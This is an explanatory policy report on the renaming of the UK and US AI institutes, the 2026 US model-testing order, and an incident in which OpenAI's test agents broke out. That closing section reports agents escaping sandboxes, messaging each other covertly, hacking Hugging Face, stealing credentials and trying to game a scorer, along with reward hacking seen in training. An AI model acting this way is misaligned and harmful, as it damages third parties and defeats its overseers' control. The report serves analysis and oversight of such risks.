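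The institute also kept parts of its old programme on society. It published a study in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, on how AI persuades people, and agreed with Google DeepMind to study AI's effect on economic activity. AI can affect both opinion and the economy without a hostile state or criminal being involved. In an October 2025 answer to the House of Lords, a minister also listed "risks from autonomous systems" as part of the institute's work (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

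Work on loss of control and alignment grew after the renaming, at least as measured by teams, tools and the large alignment grant scheme. The new name may not have caused the growth, but it did not prevent it. Bias is the only major subject from the founding paper that is missing from the later list, and ministers had explicitly excluded it.

### Budget and staff

The institute's funding changed little at first. In 2023 the Conservative government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute, and promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade if the institute could show that it still needed the money. The Labour government's June 2025 spending review gave the renamed institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. This was part of a £2 billion settlement for AI, which Highways Magazine reported ran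 from 2026–27 to 2029–30. Spread evenly over those four years, £240 million is £60 million a year, though the institute gives its funding as £66 million a year.

In October 2026, the finance minister added £120 million, half of the four-year sum. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the increase under the heading "AI Security", beside a new laboratory for detecting biological threats and a programme of AI-powered cyber defences. The increase is hard to attribute to the new name because it came 20 months after the renaming, during a period of alarming news about AI.

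Staff numbers do not show much either. The AI Security Institute said in July 2026 that it had over 100 technical staff and was growing quickly. In October the AI minister, Narayan (2026), also spoke of "over a hundred" technical experts in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Because that figure is a round minimum, it does not show whether the staff had grown. The totals for staff and money also do not show how many people work on alignment and how many on crime, which would be the best measure of the institute's priorities.

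### A security institute warns about loss of control

By autumn 2026 ministers were describing the risks the institute studies much as its founders had in 2023. On October 12 the government said it would consider whether its cyber security bill should cover the risk that autonomous AI systems evade human oversight. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were also working out how to respond to a major incident caused by AI agents.

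On November 29 the institute's two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) made a prediction about control of AI rather than about spies or criminals. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They added that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had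 reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement. The first was that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. This is close to a definition of alignment and control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, calls the planned agreement a compact "on AI safety", with the Security Institute supplying the technical expertise.

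Burnham also linked the warning to ordinary cybersecurity. Attackers, apparently using AI tools, had hit the work and pensions ministry the week before, and he told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Parliament would therefore pass the cyber security bill, which tightens the rules for services such as health, energy and water and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

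The security framing may matter more for such remedies than for the institute's research. If the bill covered loss of control, a hospital might have to protect its records against a runaway agent and report any near miss. These rules would help, but they would apply to the agent's user and would not make the developer train the agent differently. Ministers still relied mainly on persuasion to change what developers do. Narayan told developers not to release a system if they couldn't control its risks, but the institute has no power to stop a release.

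### Accepting the name and defending the subject

The Center for AI Policy, an American group that campaigned for rules on AI, accepted the new name without welcoming the change. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published on the day of the announcement, argued that "AI safety" had become a partisan term in the United States because some people took it to include emotional harm. The group said that American officials were free to copy the British name and that debating names was a waste of time. It said the important thing was that the institutes keep working on failures inside the systems as well as on misuse.

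The group compared a government that studied only AI misuse to an aviation inspector who checks the pilot and ignores the aeroplane. It said AI models had already deceived people strategically and resisted being shut down, and that officials would probably hand them more and more decisions. A model that malfunctioned in an electricity grid or a financial market could do great damage without any attacker.

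Britain's later record supports the group's main judgement. The institute took the security name and kept studying harms that AI systems could cause without a perpetrator, so the group's fear that the focus would be "limited to" harms with a clear perpetrator did not come true. But the group's position depends on someone guaranteeing what the institute studies. The institute belongs to a government department, and Kyle removed bias from its work by announcing it. A later minister could remove alignment in the same way and cite the word "security" as the reason. Campaigners who give up the name therefore need another safeguard, such as a written remit that only Parliament can change.

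A wider objection is that the security label makes useful work look out of place. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) consider the institute highly effective. They want it to help build a British industry of companies that check AI systems for public services and private customers, and think no other public body is better placed to do this. Yet they describe the institute as a security research body and say the task would need a political decision to widen its mandate. The institute's 2023 founding paper had already promised cooperation with such companies.

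### Whether the institute turned towards defence

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the military side of the announcement. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, thought the partnership with the defence laboratory showed that the government was turning its attention to frontier AI in defence and intelligence work. Khlaaf (2025) welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate the dangers of such uses. Attackers can exploit weaknesses in the models and may be able to extract sensitive training data. But she worried that "under the banner of security" the institute would examine these systems superficially and approve them before they were ready. She wanted testing independent of industry partnerships, but the government had announced its agreement with Anthropic in the same press release.

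The evidence for a turn towards defence is mixed. Beaumont came to the institute from GCHQ, where he was chief AI officer, and he reports exercises with national-security partners. But the institute's ties to defence began under its old name, and none of its seven research areas is about military uses. That list doesn't rule out secret work, since the institute would be unlikely to publish a study of a weakness in a British military system.

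The objection about independence is stronger, and it applies to the institute under both names, because the institute depends on companies for early access to their models. The founding paper relied on voluntary pledges from them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute still has no legal power to demand a model. But Beaumont says that joint tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses, including new jailbreaks that work on many different requests. This is more than superficial scrutiny, although the companies decided whether and when to share their models.

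### Whether "AI safety" had already displaced safety engineering

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, also of AI Now, argue that AI companies and AI safety groups took words such as "safety", "safety case" and "red teaming" from engineering and weakened their meanings. They think the damage began with the older label, so restoring the name AI Safety Institute would not repair it.

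Khlaaf and West begin with how engineers decided what counted as safe enough. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who developed methods for measuring the risk of nuclear power, proposed that the yearly risk of death from nuclear power should not exceed about one in 10,000 per person, which was similar to risks that people accept in everyday life. Engineers could calculate a reactor's risk, but elected officials and regulators had to decide how much risk the public should bear. Khlaaf and West argue that no public body has made this decision for AI, and that companies are setting their own limits instead.

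Engineers then test whether a particular system stays within the limit. For protective equipment, such as an automatic shut-off valve, they use four safety levels. The lowest allows the equipment to fail up to one time in ten when needed, and the strictest no more than one time in 10,000. The maker sets out the evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. Aviation regulators likewise approve a specific aircraft design, not vehicles in general.

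AI researchers mostly test models in general, asking whether a model can help with hacking or tends to deceive its users, whatever job it may later do. For the hospital's agent, an engineer in Starr's tradition would ask how often it deletes records that somebody needs, given the permissions it has there, and whether patients and regulators accept that rate. A high score on a general test of obedience would not answer those questions. Khlaaf and West also think the loose use of "safety" made it easier for Vance to dismiss safety as hand-wringing, although the power plants he praised in the same speech depend on safety engineering.

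Khlaaf and West are right that the British institute doesn't do this kind of engineering, but the institute never claimed to. Under its founding paper, its tests would not label any system "safe", and it would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Khlaaf and West mention the institute only briefly, as one of several government bodies that rely on testing a model's abilities, and they give no example of a British regulator accepting its tests in place of a safety case. Their argument is also weaker on models that may work against their operators, because a failure rate measured in ordinary use may be a poor guide to a model that behaves differently during tests. The institute's research on sandbagging addresses this problem, which doesn't arise with shut-off valves.

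### Whether governments will pay for security

Supporters of the new name can argue that protecting citizens from attack is a duty nobody disputes. Kyle called it "the main job of any government". A finance minister can defend spending on security to colleagues who would see AI safety as a worry for scientists or a burden on business. Supporters can also point out that the institute's largest increase appeared under a security heading, and that the UK government said the Challenge Fund would focus on areas critical to national security. On this view, alignment research benefits from being in an organisation that ministers see as part of the country's defences.

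That argument may explain why ministers liked the new name, but the institute also did well under the old one. In 2023 a Conservative government claimed to be spending more on AI safety than any other country. Labour kept the institute when it took power in 2024 and ran it under the old name for about seven months. By 2026 Burnham was praising a Conservative predecessor, Rishi Sunak, for founding it. When Burnham asked for more action, he spoke mainly about keeping humans in control.

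The new name also didn't guarantee the institute early access to American models, which it needs most. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report from September 2026 that the White House had asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. A government that regards frontier models as national-security assets has a reason to show them to its own agencies first, even when the other tester is an ally's security institute.

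### Names abroad

Britain had encouraged other governments to set up similar bodies, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that did, including France and Japan. The United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name in June 2025, while Canada and Australia kept the word.

By December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links these institutes, had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". Beaumont presented the change as a shared commitment to rigorous evidence. The new name was also convenient because governments could agree to measure the danger even while they disagreed about what to call it.

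In Britain, "safety" and "security" now often appear together. Jade Leung, who helped establish the institute, became its vice-chair in September 2026. The Cabinet Office's short notice, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), praises her work on "AI safety and security" three times. Burnham has since offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked it to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

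## The United States drops the word safety, then returns to testing

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that required AI companies to report their safety tests. Sixteen months later he signed an order that lets companies give the government their most capable models to test before release. The word "safety" does not appear in the new order, which is about adversaries, vulnerabilities and cyber defence. At first sight, this is the best evidence so far that security language can win support for measures that safety language could not.

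### From safety to standards

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a replacement order that made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy (Federal Register, 2025). On February 11, Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety" in his Paris speech. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute three days later, but the American one kept its name until June 3, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

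The official reasons concerned innovation and censorship. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in its title. Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had gone on for too long "under the guise of national security". But he also made a security argument himself, promising that CAISI would hold commercial AI to the country's national security standards.

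CAISI became industry's main contact in the government for testing, according to SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, a web page from its parent agency, NIST, lists CAISI's tasks and uses the name it received later. CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests for dangers to national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and is supposed to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The page does not list bias or loss of control among these risks. In 2025 a tester could demonstrate that a model wrote working attack code, but loss of control was still mostly a forecast.

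The advocacy group ARI nevertheless welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That was a fair description of the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to government tests in August 2024, when the body was still the AI Safety Institute, and both still had agreements with CAISI in 2026. The phrase "returns to testing" in this section's title could mislead, because the government never entirely stopped.

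The institute also has the same funding as when it started. It began with $10 million in March 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, and still gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. DARPA asked for more than that in 2020 for a single research programme, GARD. The two figures don't cover the period in between, but they are no evidence that dropping "safety" brought in more money, or that keeping it would have.

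### A model that finds holes in software

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but decided not to release it to the public. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, Mythos could find and exploit *zero-day vulnerabilities*, flaws that a program's maker doesn't yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. It could also combine flaws. For example, one might let a web page run its own code inside a hospital clerk's browser, and another might let that code out of the browser and into the patient records.

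Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of partners through Project Glasswing so that they could repair flaws before criminals had a similar tool. The partners have reportedly found thousands of flaws in widely used software, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI soon previewed a model with similar abilities, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to another small group.

The danger from Mythos already fitted the security framing, because the model breaks into a system when a user directs it to, so a person with bad intentions causes the harm. If Anthropic had instead withheld a model because it lied to its testers, officials would have had no enemy to defend against, and it would have been less clear which agency should respond.

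The Treasury was the first to respond to Mythos. Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial companies. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The National Cyber Director's office discussed a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. Officials also wanted to use Mythos, and the White House was looking for a way around its own ban on agencies using Anthropic's products.

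On May 5, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release (AI Law Wiki, *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026*, 2026). Together with its OpenAI and Anthropic agreements, these covered most of the leading American developers, and Trump had not yet signed anything.

### From ninety days to thirty

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on May 21, at a ceremony with the chief executives of leading AI, technology and cybersecurity companies, but he called it off at the last minute. According to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), the United States was ahead, and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

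The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer released it to selected partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order that Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days.

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the length of access the only substantive change between the two texts. BGR notes that the signed version also added the commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, to the group that the lead agencies must consult. Both versions made participation voluntary and ruled out licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

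Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits much of this to David Sacks, who still advised the president after leaving his post as White House AI adviser. According to a source familiar with the talks, Sacks won the 30-day limit and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, also pushed for the ban on licensing. That ban was already in the May draft, so they had probably won it before the cancelled ceremony.

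### The order of June 2, 2026

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, writes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order frames AI "as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". The order's full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), supports this description. Trump gave three departments the main task of setting up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework within 60 days. They were Treasury; War (his administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

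A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for scoring a model, and this one measures hacking ability. Officials use the results to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.

Under the *voluntary framework*, a developer can ask the government during development whether a new model is covered. If it is, the developer can let government testers use it for the 30 days before "trusted partners" get early access. The developer and the government can choose these partners together. For example, a company that expects to give a covered model to several banks on May 1 can let government testers use it from April 1. The public may not get the model until well after the banks do.

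If the testers find that the model can break into the software of every hospital pharmacy in the country, they can warn the company and start repairs, but the order gives them no power to delay the release. A separate clause states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory system of licences, advance clearance or permits.

Trump also told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure. Its staff coordinate the search for software flaws so that participants don't interfere with each other. They then verify reported flaws, decide which to repair first and distribute the patches. Davis Wright Tremaine compares the clearinghouse to Project Glasswing. The White House launched the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle, according to The Next Web.

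Elsewhere in the order, Trump directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools, and told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Several of these measures could help a hospital whose AI agent deleted records because an intruder had hidden an instruction in an invoice, but the measures would offer almost no help if the agent deleted the records because of how its developer had trained it.

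CSIS questions the choice of leaders. The Treasury's role reflects Bessent's own activity and concern for the banks, but much of the government's cyber expertise is in the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the National Cyber Director's office, which only advise on the clearinghouse. The White House chief of staff is among those consulted on covered models, which CSIS sees as a sign that political judgement may outweigh technical judgement.

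### The two orders side by side

The 2023 order, listed in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development*, covered much more than testing advanced models. The table compares the parts of the two orders that concern such models.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 computing operations in training | A score on a hacking benchmark |
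| Duty | Report training, security measures and red-team results | None; developers may offer up to 30 days of access |
| Risks covered | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, hacking, evasion of human control | Hacking |
| Secrecy | Public threshold, confidential company reports | Classified benchmark |
| Lead agency | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the NSA director deciding which models are covered |

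Biden's order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold based on computation rather than danger. A developer could work out before training whether it would have to report. But a well-designed smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one, and would have fallen below the threshold. The order also covered computing centres that could perform 10^20 operations a second, which at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

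Trump's trigger measures the danger more directly if the danger is hacking, but testers can apply it only once a model exists. A developer that doesn't know the threshold also has to ask the NSA whether a model crosses it. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the government could widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

Trump's 2026 order goes further than Biden's in one respect, because it lets government staff examine the model itself, whereas Biden's required companies to submit the results of their own tests. Axios had to correct its story about the planned review because it had implied that the Biden administration ran independent tests under Biden's order. However, companies can refuse to take part under Trump's order, while Biden's imposed a legal duty.

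### What came back and what did not

Government access to models before release came back, as did the idea that the most capable models need special attention, but concern about loss of control did not. The 2023 order had counted "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception among the dangers that made a model worth watching, and had required companies to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself. Neither the 2026 order nor CAISI's list of tasks includes anything similar.

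A hacking benchmark gives some information about loss of control, because a model that can't break into computers will find it harder to escape from one. But the benchmark measures what a model can do when asked. A test for loss of control has to measure what the model does without being asked, and whether its operators can stop it. The hospital's agent might score close to zero on hacking and still erase 11,000 records, because it already had the password.

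CAISI's tasks include searching for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries. This covers a Chinese model that secretly works against its users, because a rival may have planted the behaviour. The list has no matching task for an American model that behaves the same way because of faulty training. However, CAISI's research blog has an article on AI agents that cheat on tests, which is close to the wrong-goal problem, so some staff evidently still study such behaviour as a measurement problem.

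The framework seems to have the same gap. From what has leaked, it leaves out many of the core worries about AI safety, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Newspaper readers could easily miss this. The headline of Rozen (2026) is *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, but the article describes tests of "hacking capabilities".

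Rozen's story appeared on August 3, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. In September, after more reports of systems slipping out of their makers' control, Trump returned to the word "safety" and asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not explained how it will check what the companies do.

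### The order in practice

The government was influencing model releases before the framework existed. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On June 26 OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". Twelve days later the administration agreed to a broad release, more than three weeks before the framework was due.

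The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, even though no single one does. A company that has just watched the government force a rival's model off the market will treat a request as an order. The Center is close to the Democrats, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, came to the same conclusion. OpenAI's behaviour is consistent with this conclusion, though the company may also have agreed because it shared the government's worry or wanted good relations with a large customer.

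The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the president can make such decisions alone, in secret and without authority from Congress. In its hypothetical example, before an election the administration names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee, and nobody outside finds out.

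On August 3 the White House said it had met its deadline, but it would not describe the framework or name the companies that had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Its staff took invited companies through the text the next day, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody else would get the details. Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

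The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed unresolved questions about it. The legal group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages. Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) showed that nearly everything of interest in them was blacked out.

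Some of this secrecy has a practical justification, since developers who knew the test tasks could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers could learn from the tasks too. But these reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners, or to whether a company may also show its model to an allied government. Conner lists sharing models with foreign governments as an open question. As with Richard Clarke's classified warnings about cyberattacks in 1999, outsiders can't judge the danger.

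CAISI has also become more secretive. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing reports on its evaluations for national security reasons, according to Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. CAISI's website still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June.

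The centre has also been unstable. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. In October the White House planned to bring in three senior CAISI officials, who would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre more attention and perhaps more than $10 million a year.

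In September Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre got its third name, changing from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still using the old term in December. To AI developers, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, so the new name could suggest that the centre is preparing for such a system. But its tasks are worded almost exactly as they were in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

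### Why the administration changed course

The best-supported explanation is that Mythos forced the government to act. The bankers' meeting, the talk of licensing, the three new testing agreements and the draft order all came within about seven weeks of the model's announcement. The order's content also fits alarm about a model that finds holes in software. Its benchmark covers hacking, and it would set up a clearinghouse for patches and give a leading role to the department that looks after the banks. The benchmark leaves out biological and chemical weapons, which are just as much a national-security matter and were already among CAISI's tasks. Officials looking for any measure they could describe as security would probably have included them.

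There is some evidence against this. One of Axios's sources said the plan for Pentagon testing was in progress before Mythos came out, in which case the model only sped it up. CSIS argues that Mythos changed little, because the order is voluntary and most of the big developers had already agreed to tests. Even if the order added little, officials had begun discussing compulsory testing and licences, which they had not done the previous year.

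Changes in personnel explain less. Sacks, who wanted industry left alone, no longer ran AI policy from inside the White House, and Bessent and Cairncross had taken a larger part, which may have made it easier to raise the subject. But Sacks still helped to stop one order and shorten the testing period in the next, and Trump disliked the first version. CSIS concluded that the "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible, "still rule the roost". The online post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* instead called the order a major win for officials worried about safety and a significant loss for Sacks's side. Both say that only the number of days changed much between the drafts, so they differ mainly in what they had expected. Personnel may explain the order's terms better than why it was issued.

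Events in 2025 give some support to the idea that security wording made testing acceptable. The institute dropped "safety" from its name and survived under a president who had revoked the order it worked under and a vice president who mocked safety. It's hard to know whether it would have survived under its old name, because no official has said in a published memo or interview that the name mattered.

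The two drafts allow a rough test of whether security framing explains the reversal of 2026. Both were about security, were voluntary and ruled out licences. Trump refused to sign the first but signed the second twelve days later, after his advisers had cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. Lobbying and further news during those twelve days could also have changed his mind, but security wording alone did not get the first draft signed. Officials also used the language of safety in these months. Hassett compared AI to medicines, which regulators approve for safety, and Bessent promised that things would "stay safe".

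The wording may have had more influence on who runs the tests. An order about adversaries and vulnerabilities is a natural fit for the NSA, whose work is usually secret, whereas NIST normally publishes its standards. But the choice of agency could instead have shaped the wording, since the government needed people who understand hacking and many of them work at the NSA.

Britain's renamed institute still studies loss of control, so a government can do this work under a security label. American officials chose to test only for hacking, but they could have added a test for loss of control to the NSA's benchmark without changing any of their language about national defence.

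## One incident, two explanations: OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to break in and bring back a hidden code. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents in *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments that were supposed to have no internet access. It had switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking. Between July 8 and July 13, without being told to, some of the agents reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained passwords, some internal data and four private collections of code.

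Hugging Face noticed the intruder, reported the break-in to law enforcement and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents were the intruder, and it publicly admitted this the next day. The agents had stolen passwords, but there was no human attacker.

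### What the agents were doing

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They read transcripts that included the reasoning that models write out as they work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

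According to early accounts, the agents were trying to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right code for any task. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained the code in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' results.

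Some agents noted that the attack was out of bounds and carried on. Others refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". But over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI agreed the scope with them and could remove non-public information. They say they flagged any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR and Redwood both specialise in the danger that AI turns against its operators, so they had reason to look for it, but the quotations come from the agents' transcripts.

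### The security explanation

*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) gives the fullest account of the event as a security failure. Horatau, a security engineer, argues that OpenAI took models trained to find security holes, put them in an environment not built to hold hostile code, and then acted surprised. Each agent had its own container, but all of them could reach one shared service connected to the internet, and many logged in to it with the same credentials. Security engineers have dealt with leaky sandboxes for over 30 years. Browser makers assume that someone will eventually escape the browser's sandbox, so they put further barriers and alarms behind it.

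OpenAI also had warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the holes it knew about and restarted the tests on July 7. A day later the agents had a new message board.

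Other experts pointed to the same causes. Pilling told IT Brew that such a test should be run on machines with no internet connection. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's CSET thought OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy". A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* compared security in AI companies to the culture of a graduate computer-science lab, and found this ironic in people who talk about safety all the time.

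According to The Stack, an OpenAI engineer had publicly described, two weeks before the failure, how the company used small virtual machines to keep code from escaping, so ignorance of this safeguard does not explain the failure. After the incident, OpenAI made the virtual machines compulsory throughout the research environment, which suggests that some tests had run without them.

### The safety explanation

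On the other account, the hole in the environment explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. OpenAI's own investigators identified four kinds of misaligned behaviour that contributed. The agents looked for ways to cheat, kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and took over goals from one another. Such cheating is called *reward hacking* because the model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend.

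The models learned some of this behaviour in training. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that had to set a particular time for a post on a practice social media site, although the site had no option for this. The agent took control of the computer it was running on and changed the time that way, and the training system rewarded it. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack.

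The agents were more active on harder tasks. In ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to reach the board.

Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, says that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless developers train them otherwise, and that competition gives companies little reason to add safety controls when their rivals don't. If he is right, better containment helps only where a model can be isolated. OpenAI can seal off a test, but a hospital's agent needs access to the hospital's files to do its job, and it will still have whatever habits it learned in training.

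Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, Cotra wrote, the incident felt "more than 50%" of the way to an AI takeover. Cotra expects that by about the end of February 2027, agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that they might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. The capability forecast can be checked, but the 50 percent is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover.

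The two explanations overlap more than their supporters suggest, because weak isolation helped produce the bad behaviour. The agents that set up the July message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were open. During training, agents that found a gap could earn a reward for using it. Stronger isolation in May might therefore have changed what the model learned as well as what it could access.

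### Predictions and disputed facts

| | Security explanation | Safety explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Shared services, shared passwords, ignored alarms | Training that rewarded getting round obstacles |
| Prediction | The same models stay put in a well-built environment | More capable models find other ways round, including in ordinary work |
| Advice | Separate, monitor, assume that one barrier will fail | Change the training, test behaviour before any use, slow down if the tests go badly |
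| Evidence against it | Repeated escapes from well-built environments | Models that behave well wherever they have open access |

The instructions OpenAI gave the agents could decide part of the argument, but OpenAI has not published them, as Forlini notes. In *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, Lovely explains that if OpenAI urged the agents to show off their hacking by any means, they might have taken the instructions further than intended. If it told them to stay inside the sandbox, he writes, they ignored a clear limit. In reasoning that bears on this question, one agent wrote that the task was to attack the assigned target, "not external HF" (Hugging Face).

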